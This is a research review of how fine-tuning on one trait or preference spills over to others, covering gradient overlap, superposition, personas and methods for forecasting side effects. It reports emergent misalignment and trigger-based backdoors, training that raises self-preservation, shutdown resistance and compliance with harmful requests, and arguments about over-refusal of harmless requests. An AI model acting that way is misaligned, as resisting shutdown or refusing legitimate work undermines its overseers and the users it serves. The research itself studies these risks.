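Some models are better than others at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, so they don't all face the same trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering dangerous ones. In *RefusalBench*, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of requests about harmless proteins and 82% of those in the most dangerous group. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% and 100%, and DeepSeek V3.2 refused 0% and 1%. A developer can sometimes reduce both kinds of error by making the model better at telling the requests apart, but can't do so just by making it more or less willing to refuse.

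### Caution on purpose

Röttger and colleagues argue that refusing harmless requests does not obviously cause harm itself, so some of these refusals may be worth tolerating if the model becomes much safer. They give the example of a question about staging a massacre for a television show. Most people who ask it may be harmless, but a model that answers anything presented as fiction would also answer a dangerous request that mentions a novel. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to forget how to make a weapon may also want it to forget related facts from which a user could work out the method.

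This is a good argument for refusing requests that could disguise the target or help someone reach it. It doesn't justify refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, since the answer wouldn't help a murderer. The argument is also weaker when refusals cause harm, as they might if a model won't help someone defend a hospital's network. Weidener and colleagues add that more and more biologists use models to run a series of steps automatically, and one refusal can stop the series.

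## Why does training on one concept move related ones?

A language model uses the same weights to answer questions about cycling, trains and cheese, so training it on one topic can change its answers about the others. For a single small training step, a short calculation gives the size of that change. It is harder to explain why some concepts overlap so much inside the network, and the proposed causes range from individual neurons to the characters a model can play.

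### One training step

Let f(x) be a number that the model produces for an input x, such as its rating of cycling, and let g(x) be its gradient, which gives its sensitivity to each weight. A training step that raises f(x) moves the weights by a small multiple η of g(x). If the step is small enough that the gradients hardly change, the output for another input x′ changes by

change in f(x′) = η × g(x) · g(x′)

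The target's own output changes by η × g(x) · g(x). Dividing one by the other gives the predicted spillover ratio:

spillover ratio = g(x) · g(x′) / g(x) · g(x)

In the simplest model, each concept has a list of features, each feature has a weight, and a concept's rating is the sum of its features' weights. The gradient of the rating with respect to the weights is then the list of features. Suppose the three features are low emissions, transport, and being part of a house.

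| Concept | Features | Overlap with cycling | Rise when cycling rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling (target) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Home insulation (related) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wallpaper (unrelated) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Training on cycling adds 0.5 to the weights for low emissions and transport. This also raises the preference for insulation, which shares the low-emissions feature with cycling. The preference for wallpaper doesn't change, because wallpaper shares a feature with insulation but none with cycling.

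Real test questions have more in common than this, because they usually share a format and a request for a rating. We can represent what they share with a fourth feature that equals 1 for every input. The overlaps become 3, 2 and 1, so insulation now rises by 0.67 and wallpaper by 0.33. Wallpaper's rise is all drift, and subtracting it from the rises for cycling and insulation leaves 0.67 and 0.33. Their ratio is 0.5, the same as without the fourth feature. Subtracting the control's rise removes the drift exactly here, but only because wallpaper and cycling have nothing else in common.

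An inner product is the same in either order. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) concludes from this that one example should teach the model exactly as much about another as the reverse, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states the symmetry as a theorem for a single step. Spillover ratios can still differ by direction. In the version with three features, raising wallpaper by 1 raises insulation by 1, while raising insulation by 1 raises wallpaper by only 0.5. Hunter and colleagues found that the spillover between two traits was only weakly symmetric after supervised fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.18) and more so after GRPO (0.56). The weak symmetry after supervised fine-tuning counts against the simplest form of the gradient explanation, but it doesn't rule out gradient overlap as the cause,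 because their runs took many steps and moved some traits much further than others.

### From ratings to words

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, so one number per input is not enough. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a training step into three factors. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies their method to needless refusals, writes the change for a training example (x, y) as

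Δ log π(y | x′) = −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of the step size.

- G is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training answer. It is large when the answer is one the model would rarely give, and close to zero once the model has learned it.
- K holds the inner products of the gradients, one for each pair of possible tokens.
- A converts changes in the tokens' raw scores into changes in log-probability. If every token's score rises equally, the probabilities stay the same.

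For example, a training step that makes a network more likely to classify a handwritten 4 as a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two shapes have similar gradients. Refusals can spread in the same way from a dangerous prompt to a harmless one with similar gradients. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token of the reply, because each later token also depends on the tokens before it.

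Ren and Sutherland also found that two texts by the same language model can look very similar to the network even when their meanings are unrelated. In most of the preference experiments, language models wrote the training data, and often a single model wrote a whole dataset. Some of the spread in those experiments could therefore come from a shared writing style. A control dataset written by the same model would reveal this, but one from a different source might not.

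The formula describes one step, and fine-tuning takes hundreds. If K stays roughly the same throughout, a whole run is a weighted sum of single steps. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, found K relatively stable in a network trained on digits, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* cites evidence that relative influence also stays fairly stable when developers fine-tune language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies fine-tuning with a first-order approximation around the starting weights. But Ren concedes that this kind of theory doesn't easily describe how a network of realistic size learns new features. If training on cycling creates a feature that insulation also uses, gradients measured before training won't reflect it.

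### Pushing one answer down

Some training methods, including DPO and unlearning by gradient ascent, lower the probability of bad answers. This can change other answers in a way that has little to do with similarity. Ren calls this the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model asked to choose a sauce gives pesto a probability of 70%, ketchup 29% and mustard 1%. A large training step against mustard lowers mustard's raw score and raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so pesto's score rises most. With a step size of 1, pesto ends at 78%, ketchup at 22% and mustard at 0.2%. Ketchup loses about a quarter of its probability even though the training step targeted only mustard.

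Squeezing strengthens whatever the model already preferred, and the effect is largest when the answer being pushed down was already unlikely. Squeezing might have contributed to the rise of pesto that Parikh saw after DPO, if pesto was already the leading answer by then. A researcher who looks only at ratings or choice rates could easily mistake this effect for a new preference.

### When spillover is unavoidable

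Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under certain conditions fine-tuning on a few examples must change the model's output elsewhere. The tangent space of the training examples is the set of directions in which combinations of their gradients can move the weights. Tangent-space overlap, γ, is a measure of how strongly other outputs respond to movement in those directions. Its square is the smallest average squared change in those outputs that a step of length 1 within the tangent space can cause. For training that minimizes squared error, the theorem gives

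spillover ≥ c × (γ × r / σ)²

Here r is the size of the correction that the training examples require, σ is the largest change in the training outputs that a step of length 1 can cause, and c is a constant. Spillover is half the average squared change in the other outputs.

The proof uses two facts. Making a correction of size r requires the weights to move by roughly r/σ or more. Because the weights move almost entirely within the tangent space, each unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least γ. In the cycling example, a step of length 1 in the direction of cycling's features raises cycling by 1.41 and insulation by 0.71. Raising cycling by 1 therefore takes a step of length 0.71, which raises insulation by 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5, the same answer as before.

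Keeping updates small therefore doesn't prevent spillover. When Awasthi and colleagues penalized movement of the weights in a small attention network, the weights moved much less, but spillover stayed large wherever the overlap was large. Because γ depends on the least disruptive direction, the theorem's guarantee weakens as the number of training examples grows, and it may be negligible for a dataset of thousands even if most directions cause a lot of spillover. The theorem also assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, and the experiments used small networks and artificial data, so the link to language models is still a conjecture.

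In one of their experiments, spillover increased when they kept the training inputs the same and moved the test inputs further away. This seems to contradict the evidence that preferences fade with distance, but the distances aren't comparable. The inputs were lists of random numbers, and the more distant ones were longer vectors. A linear model responds twice as strongly to a vector that is twice as long. For example, doubling the features of insulation to (2, 0, 2) increases its distance from cycling from 1.4 units to 2.4, but also doubles its rise from 0.5 to 1.

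Semantic distance roughly reflects how many features two concepts share. Greek shares more with Latin than linguistics does, so its gradients probably overlap more with Latin's. If gradient overlap causes spillover, semantic distance should predict spillover only to the extent that it tracks that overlap. It should fail for pairs such as free-market economics and the starboard side of a ship, which have little in common except the word "right". GradSim and CLaRE, the two scores from model-editing research, are meant to measure the overlap more directly, with mixed success.

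### Features that share space by accident

Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which is possible if features share neurons. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, individual neurons typically respond to several independent features, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026). Training that changes such a neuron to adjust one feature can then disturb another that is unrelated in meaning.

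Random directions give a rough estimate of how much two features overlap by accident. Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n. Llama 3 8B's internal representation has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016. If cycling and chess were single features with that overlap, a 10-point rise for cycling would move chess by about 0.16 points. The total effect could be larger, because real features may overlap more than random directions do and each concept uses many features.

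Accidental overlap has a random sign. It might make cycling training raise the preference for chess slightly and lower the preference for jazz slightly, and its average effect over many controls would be close to zero. The fourth feature in the worked example is common to all inputs, so it would push every control the same way. A researcher with a single control can't tell the two effects apart, and one who reports only the average over 50 controls would miss accidental overlap.

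Accidental overlap should also differ from model to model. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* points out that two networks can hold the same features but compress them differently. Hunter and colleagues found that the spillover from supervised fine-tuning in one model predicted the spillover in others fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Accidental overlap alone would not produce that agreement. But two of their three models were the base and finished versions of the same Qwen model, so those two could share the same accidental overlap.

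### Political neurons

Zhang and colleagues looked for the neurons (individual units in a feed-forward block) that spread a political stance from one topic to others. For each of the six IdeoINST topics, they fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of the model, ran both on the same text, and measured how much each neuron's activity differed. They listed the 5% of neurons with the largest differences for each topic. They classified neurons on all six lists as general political neurons, and the rest of each list as specific to its topic.

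General political neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%. The cutoff fixed the total at 5%, but not the overlap between topics, and 87% of the neurons on a typical topic's list were on every other list as well. That is far more than chance would produce, but the researchers did not adjust for how active a neuron normally is, so neurons whose activity varies a lot could top every list, political or not. Making the same lists for models trained on formal and casual writing would show how many of these neurons have anything to do with politics.

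The patching tests are better evidence. While the original, left-leaning model wrote its answers, the researchers replaced the activity of selected neurons with activity recorded from a copy trained to lean right. Replacing the general neurons moved the answers to the right on all topics. Replacing the neurons specific to one topic moved answers on that topic a lot and answers on other topics only a little. The general set is nearly seven times as large, which could help explain its broader effect, but size can't explain why the smaller set mostly affected its own topic.

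If the spread happens through the general neurons, keeping them fixed during training should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with InhibitFT, which freezes the general neurons and trains the rest of the model as usual. For comparison, they froze randomly chosen neurons instead. The table gives their coupling scores for Llama-3.1-8B. A higher score means that training on one topic changes the others more.

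| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | General political neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The researchers report an average reduction of about 20% across their four models. In this model, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.42, which matches that figure as an absolute fall but is a relative fall of about a third. The reduction ranged from about half for crime to less than a tenth for science. The researchers also report that the trained topic still shifted as intended.

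The general neurons matter, but about two-thirds of the coupling remained when they were frozen. Training can presumably reach the same result through other weights. Freezing more neurons did not help either. The score fell sharply as the cutoff rose to 5%, hardly changed at 7.5%, and was higher again at a cutoff of 25%. The researchers think a looser cutoff no longer separates the two kinds of neuron properly.

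The instructions pushed the models to take a side, which weakens this measure as it did the one Chen and colleagues used. The judge here also had no neutral label, so a slight tilt could count as much as firm partisanship.

### Text that every prompt shares

In a chat model, the fourth feature in the worked example corresponds to the prompt tokens that conversations share. Every conversation contains the same markers for the start of a turn, and often the same opening instructions. The piggyback hypothesis, from June 2026, is that learned behaviour spreads through these shared tokens. A model trained to praise cycling in chats may partly learn to be enthusiastic whenever it sees the turn markers.

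One well-known result fits this idea. As Hunter and colleagues note, models trained to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase is present become broadly misaligned only when that phrase is present. The training prompts and the affected test prompts share the trigger. OpenAI's goblins fit less well because they also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy instructions, though those conversations still shared the rest of the chat format with the training conversations.

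Shared tokens can't fully explain how preferences spread. They appear in questions about both Greek and geology, so they can't explain why a preference for Latin spread much more to Greek than to geology. They are a more plausible explanation for drift.

If the hypothesis is right, a developer should be able to reduce the spread by adding filler examples that contain the shared tokens but train a different response. In the example with four features, suppose the training data also includes wallpaper, with its rating held at the original level. The smallest weight change that meets both targets raises insulation by 0.4 instead of 0.67, and would raise a concept that has only the fourth feature by 0.2 instead of 0.33. The choice of filler matters because part of the reduction for insulation comes from the feature it shares with wallpaper.

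### Characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this spread by treating each training example as evidence about the speaker. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers the user. On this account, each example makes versions of the Assistant that would have given the training answer more likely, and other versions less likely. The model's other answers then shift toward those that the more likely versions would give.

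Bayes' rule also applies to characters, as it does to values. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely to slip a security flaw into someone's code. One example of such a flaw cuts the odds to about 2 to 1, and a second makes the Assistant about 25 times as likely to be malicious as well-meaning.

The persona explanation accounts for some otherwise very odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. The bird names and the number of states have little in common except the period in which someone would have written both. The explanation also fits the country-music model, whose views on German policy came to match those of a right-wing party, and the models that picked up more habits from helpful characters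 than from rude ones.

Studies of models' internal activity offer some support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared models before and after harmful fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the bad behaviour more strongly than any other. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out a character the model had already learned.

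Marks and colleagues also point to inoculation prompting, in which the developer keeps the insecure code in the training data but changes the prompts to ask for it. Models trained this way don't become broadly misaligned. An assistant that writes insecure code on request is only following instructions, so the example is no longer evidence of malice, and the odds in the calculation above would stay at 99 to 1. But the piggyback hypothesis predicts the same result. The new request appears in every training prompt and in none of the test prompts, so the model could learn to write insecure code only when the request is present, much as it does with a trigger. Researchers could test the two explanations by adding an equally long but irrelevant instruction to the training prompts instead. This should prevent misalignment about as well as the real request if shared tokens are the cause, but hardly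 at all if the model is drawing conclusions about character.

A coin-flip experiment in the same work is awkward for a pure persona explanation. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's voice that promised a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to a task it preferred, while the pretrained version of the model typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preference had spread to text written as the user, even though the result of a user's coin flip should not depend on what the Assistant prefers.

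Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas explain everything. Hunter and colleagues found that different ways of training the same trait cause different spillover, which is evidence against the strongest version of the persona explanation.

### Which explanations compete?

Any preference learned by gradient descent reaches other concepts through the weights they share. The open question is why the gradients overlap. Shared meaning, superposition, shared prompt tokens and personas are all possible reasons, so these explanations are compatible with gradient overlap, and more than one can apply in the same training run. Tangent-space overlap extends the idea of gradient overlap from one training example to several.

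Explanations based on personas and neurons can also be descriptions of the same process at two levels. If a model can play a conservative, something in the network has to represent that character, and the general political neurons may be part of it. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that training on different narrow kinds of bad behaviour changed the weights in similar directions, and that blends of the resulting models were still harmful. A malicious persona should appear in the weights as roughly this kind of shared direction. Such a persona may also be easier to learn than a narrow behaviour, since Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that general misalignment fits the training data better than the narrow kind.

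The explanations do make different predictions about what would happen if a developer trained a model to favour cycling and then varied the experiment:

| Possible cause | Variation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning | Repeat the training on unrelated base models | The same related concepts rise in each |
| Superposition | Repeat the training on unrelated base models | A given control rises in some models and falls in others |
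| Shared prompt tokens | Test with different text around the same questions | Spillover shrinks by a similar amount for all concepts |
| Persona | Give the same praise of cycling to a motor-racing fan instead of an environmental campaigner | Motorcycles rise more and insulation less |

The last comparison needs the most care because a racing fan who mentions engines while praising bicycles would teach the model about engines directly. Any increase in its preference for motorcycles could then come from the wording. The university stories in *Story Imprinting* suggest a way to avoid this. The developer could keep every answer identical and reveal the speaker's other interests only through an incidental detail, such as a poster on the wall behind him.

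## Can the spread be predicted before training?

Developers can predict part of the spread before training, but not reliably. In the widest comparison so far, the best way to predict the spread in one model was to give other models the same training. Methods that needed no training did worse. Researchers have been better at predicting where a known bad behaviour will appear than which new behaviours to look for.

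### Twenty-four traits, one at a time

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits from psychology and AI safety, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and a taste for risk. They raised one trait at a time and measured what happened to the other 23. They used four methods:

- a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to show the trait
- in-context learning, with eight example answers in the prompt
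- SFT on 50 example answers
- GRPO, with the judge's score for the trait as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained base version and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The study comprised 240 runs, though not every method suited every model, since a base model has no system prompt. The researchers discarded 24 runs in which the target trait barely changed. SFT failed to make either finished model more agreeable or more caring towards users and animals, perhaps because both already scored high on these traits. The SFT results for finished models therefore don't show what happens when a developer successfully teaches care, one of the values developers most want to teach.

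### The spillover score

The change in trait B after training on trait A is S(A → B). A judge model gives each answer a score s from 0 to 100. The researchers convert the scores to log-odds, average them over the test questions for trait B, and divide by σ_B, the standard deviation of the log-odds for that trait across questions and models:

z_B = average of ln(q / (1 − q)) / σ_B, where q = (s + 0.5) / 101

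S(A → B) = z_B after raising A − z_B before

The extra half point keeps the logarithm finite when the judge gives 0 or 100. When σ_B is 2, S is 0.68 if every answer's score rises from 50 to 80 and 0.74 if every score rises from 80 to 95, even though the second rise is half as large in points.

In a typical run, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target (a median ratio of 0.27), and they moved further when the target moved further. The ratio uses the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, so rises and falls don't cancel out. Random noise in the scores therefore adds to the ratio, which would be above zero even if training affected only the target.

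Each forecast was judged by its rank correlation with the measured changes, ranked from the largest fall to the largest rise across every combination of target trait, measured trait and model. Rank correlation doesn't measure whether the forecast got the size of each change right, but a developer who only needs to know which traits to check first doesn't need the sizes.

### Which forecasts worked

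For SFT, 1,426 combinations remained after the researchers removed the failed runs. The table shows how well each forecast ranked them.

| Basis of the forecast | Training needed first | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | One run on each | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | None | 0.58 |
| Drift (the average effect of training on other traits) | Many runs | 0.58 |
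| GRPO for the same trait | One run | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | About 0.35 |
| Training on neutral data | A few runs | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | None | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | None | About 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, S(B → A) | One run for trait B | 0.18 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in rank that a forecast accounts for. It is about half for the best forecast, a third for the system prompt and an eighth for Claude.

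The best forecast may work because all three models trained on the same 50 answers for each trait. If the answers meant to show a taste for risk also sound overconfident, all three models will probably become more confident. Their agreement would then come from the data rather than from anything the models have in common. Training the other models on a second set of answers for the same trait would show how much of the 0.71 depends on the shared answers.

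Drift predicted side effects as well as the system prompt did, although its predictions barely depend on the trait being trained. They are nearly the same for honesty as for narcissism. Much of the predictable spillover therefore has little to do with the trait the developer is trying to change, which makes a correlation of 0.58 less impressive than it sounds. A useful next step would be to test how well the other forecasts predict the spillover that remains after subtracting drift.

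In-context examples predicted SFT spillover well in the base model (0.67) but poorly in the finished Qwen model (0.16). This fits the mixed results of using few-shot prompts to preview a political slant in GPT-4.1, which is also a finished model. The forecasts ranked differently for GRPO. The same training on other models was again the best predictor (0.63), but the reverse effect came second (0.56), ahead of the system prompt (0.52). A trial run with SFT is therefore not a reliable guide for a developer who plans to use RL.

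### Asking a model

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the test questions and the judge's instructions, but it saw no results. The researchers gave it one of eight theories, such as that fine-tuning mostly teaches a writing style or that it shifts the model's persona. In other runs, they told it to use any method or its intuition. The correlations between its predictions and the results ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly improved on predicting without one. Three repeats of the "any method" instruction scored between 0.29 and 0.35, so small differences between theories mean little. A poor score doesn't refute a theory, because Claude may have applied it badly.

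The researchers asked each model whether training it on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's best forecasts.

One of the eight theories was that traits spread in models the way they correlate in people. Claude matched each trait to its nearest human equivalent and predicted the spread from correlations that psychologists have found. These predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the measured spread overall, and 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest human correlations. They worked fairly well for effects on narcissism and power-seeking, but for effects on self-preservation the correlation was slightly negative (−0.14).

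The correlation between two traits in humans is also the same in both directions, but the effect of training one trait on the other can depend on which is trained. Training the models to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as forecast, but training them to be narcissistic lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08, against a forecast of 0.60. The forecast also missed some very large effects. For example, training the models to express more certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2, when the forecast was almost no change.

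### Training on nothing in particular

The neutral datasets, which the researchers call "nothing in particular", provide a second estimate of drift. The table compares the two estimates for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Trait | Average effect of training on other traits | Effect of neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

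Both kinds of training moved the model towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, the first column's figures correlated at 0.88 with the original difference between the base model and the finished one. Scores moving to the middle of the scale could explain some of that correlation, but it was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for each trait's starting score. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that the developer's training gave the model. If so, a developer with access to the base model can forecast drift by running the tests on it.

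In the table, the two estimates agree on direction but differ in size by a factor of roughly three to five. One reason may be that several of the 24 traits, such as narcissism and power-seeking, tend to rise together. The average over all the traits therefore includes some real spillover, and subtracting it would remove part of what a researcher wants to measure. A different set of traits would give a different estimate of drift.

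The spread also depends on which model writes the training answers. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers that three other models had written without any instruction to show a trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini. For Nemotron, the correlation was only 0.38, which was no better than chance. Running the tests on the model that will write the data is therefore an easy precaution.

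### Three clusters of traits

If traits move in groups, a developer could forecast a change in one trait from the group it belongs to. Hunter and colleagues looked for such groups among 19 of the traits with exploratory factor analysis, a method that psychologists use to find a few hidden dimensions behind many test scores. They found three:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy
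- agreeableness and care for users and animals, as opposed to punitiveness and spitefulness
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

These account for about half of the variation. They appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. Before the analysis, the researchers subtracted each method's average effect on each trait, so the clusters do not come from drift. This is probably the study's best evidence that some spillover depends on the target and follows a pattern shared across models.

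The clusters are less certain for SFT alone, because the analysis pooled all four methods and the SFT runs by themselves supported only one or two factors. Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics did not fit well into any cluster, and benign training raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait.

### Cooperative and harmful

Cooperation training made all three models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. On average, it also lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. A developer would probably expect it to make a model kinder. The table gives the largest rises in worrying traits after training on benign traits.

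| Trait trained with SFT | Worrying trait that rose | Average S |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Appetite for risk | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Drift explains part of this. Training Qwen3.5-9B on other traits also raised its compliance with harmful requests, by 0.56 on average, so training on cooperation probably caused only part of the 0.84 rise. These effects are also the largest of several hundred, and luck tends to inflate the largest ones, although each had the same sign in all three models. The rise in self-preservation is easier to believe because it resembles an independent result, in which a GPT-4.1 model trained to claim consciousness also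 expressed a wish for more power.

The researchers trained each model only once per trait and method, so they don't know how much a second run would differ. One judge model produced all the scores, except in the check on 1,200 answers. Two of the three models have 9 billion parameters, and the clusters and surprising pairs may differ in larger models.

### Can experts tell from the data?

Developers also read their training data to look for problems. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They built 6,575 small datasets, each of which causes one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed, without obviously showing it. They found these datasets with several automated searches, including one that repeatedly rewrote dataset descriptions and kept those that worked best. One dataset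 consists of everyday questions with nothing about distress, but a model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies.

Ye and colleagues then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick each one's side effect from the list of eight behaviours. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials, and GPT-5.6 sol was right in 86%. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct.

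The lenient scoring makes both results hard to interpret. Of the 64 datasets, 67% made the small test model more likely to resist shutdown, so always predicting this would have scored about 67% and beaten the experts. Ye and colleagues think the behaviour was so common because fine-tuning made the model engage with questions about shutdown that it had previously answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. If only the intended behaviour counts, the experts scored 21%, slightly above the 12.5% expected by chance, and GPT-5.6 sol scored 57%. Larger language models were not always better at the task.

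The searches tended to select datasets with side effects that are hard to spot, so people might make better predictions about ordinary data. But a developer is unlikely to need a forecast for data whose effect is obvious.

The same datasets also test whether a trial on a small model predicts what the data will do to other models. Ye and colleagues had searched with a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets caused the same behaviour in all five of the other models they trained, which had up to 14 billion parameters. This supports Hunter and colleagues' finding that other models are a good guide. But the rate was 84% for datasets whose effect three language models had all correctly predicted, and 53% for datasets whose effect none of the three had predicted. Trials on a small model are therefore less reliable for the side effects that a developer is likely to miss when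 reading the data.

### Forecasts from the model's internal activity

Reading the data takes no account of how the model itself represents it. Persona vectors, a method from 2025, are meant to fill that gap. A researcher records the model's internal activity during answers that show a trait and answers that don't. The difference between the two averages is a vector v that represents the trait. The researcher then runs the untrained model on the planned training answers and on its own answers to the same questions, and compares the average activity h:

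forecast for trait B = (h for the training answers − h for the model's own answers) · v_B

In an invented example, the training answers score 3.0 along the vector for flattery and the model's own answers score 1.0. For recklessness, the scores are 1.2 and 1.1. The forecast for each trait is the difference between the two scores, 2.0 for flattery and 0.1 for recklessness, so the developer should worry about flattery first. This forecast can be made without training the model, and it can flag data that looks harmless to a reader. But the developer has to name the trait beforehand, so the forecast can't reveal a side effect that nobody thought of.

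*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* cites the persona-vector work as evidence that a shift towards a persona vector can predict a change in behaviour. Hunter and colleagues' results suggest caution about treating traits as simple directions. In an earlier version of their study, they measured how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits changed the average activity of Qwen3-8B-Base. About half the length of each change lay along one direction shared by all the fine-tuned models, which looks like drift. After they removed that direction, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in activity than random pairs. These change vectors describe the effect of training and were not built like persona vectors, so the result is only indirect evidence against the persona-vector method.

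Wang et al. report a related measure, a "toxic persona" feature that can be used to predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment. It requires the trained model, so developers may be able to use it to detect a problem before users notice, but not before training.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment can be predicted from how the original model represents text, before any harmful fine-tuning. It also argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization that depends on the training data, and that explaining it with personas is a mistake. Successful predictions would be good evidence that emergent misalignment is predictable in this way, but weaker evidence against the persona explanation, because the original model's representations could also determine when a persona becomes active.

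### Bird names, Israeli food and the Terminator

Some fine-tuning affects subjects that seem to have nothing to do with the training data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on only 208 examples of archaic bird names, and it acted as if it were in the 19th century. When they trained the model to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, it behaved as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. When they trained it to name only Israeli foods, it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The last result resembles the cheese and country-music experiments, and it shows a preference about food spreading to politics without any explanation in the training data.

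Betley and colleagues explain the bird names with the same kind of Bayesian argument used for cheese. A model with a 19th-century persona would be far more likely to produce the old names than a modern assistant would. But a model that adopts the persona only when asked about birds would fit the data equally well, so the outcome depends on which of the two was more natural for the model before training. Betley and colleagues suggest that the general persona was more natural because the pretraining data included many 19th-century writers but none who wrote like one only when naming birds. This is plausible, but, as they acknowledge, it explains the result after the fact. Predicting the result would require listing the possible personas and estimating how natural each one is for the model before training.

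Making the list is the harder part. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator, the robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, has from the second film onwards. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model sometimes adopted the first Terminator's murderous goals, which were not in the training data. The researchers agreed with a reader's objection that a fan of the films could have guessed this, but replied that a developer will not usually know which background knowledge a model might draw on. Even a fan could have guessed wrong, because in a later film a good Terminator protects the heroine in 1984 and, according to the training data, has done so since 1973.

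A further experiment suggests a limit on any forecast made from the data alone. The researchers trained models to act as a particular US president when the prompt contained a string of digits with that president's number hidden in a fixed position. The string "57201609", for example, stood for the 16th president, Abraham Lincoln. They left some presidents out of the training data. Some runs learned the rule and reached perfect accuracy on the missing presidents, while others stayed at chance. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training, and all of them learned the training examples about equally smoothly. In a case like this, the best possible forecast is a probability that the model will learn the rule. Ye and colleagues also found that some of their datasets did not produce the same side effect when the training was repeated.

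Betley and colleagues offer no general theory for predicting these effects and think one may be difficult to find. They note that other researchers have methods for predicting one special case, emergent misalignment, without fine-tuning on the data.

### Small differences in the data

Even for emergent misalignment, a description of the data may not be enough to predict the result. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affects a model's later behaviour. Training on one 5% subset of the harmful examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% subset produced 20%. A person, or Claude, who knew only that the data was bad advice would make the same forecast for both.

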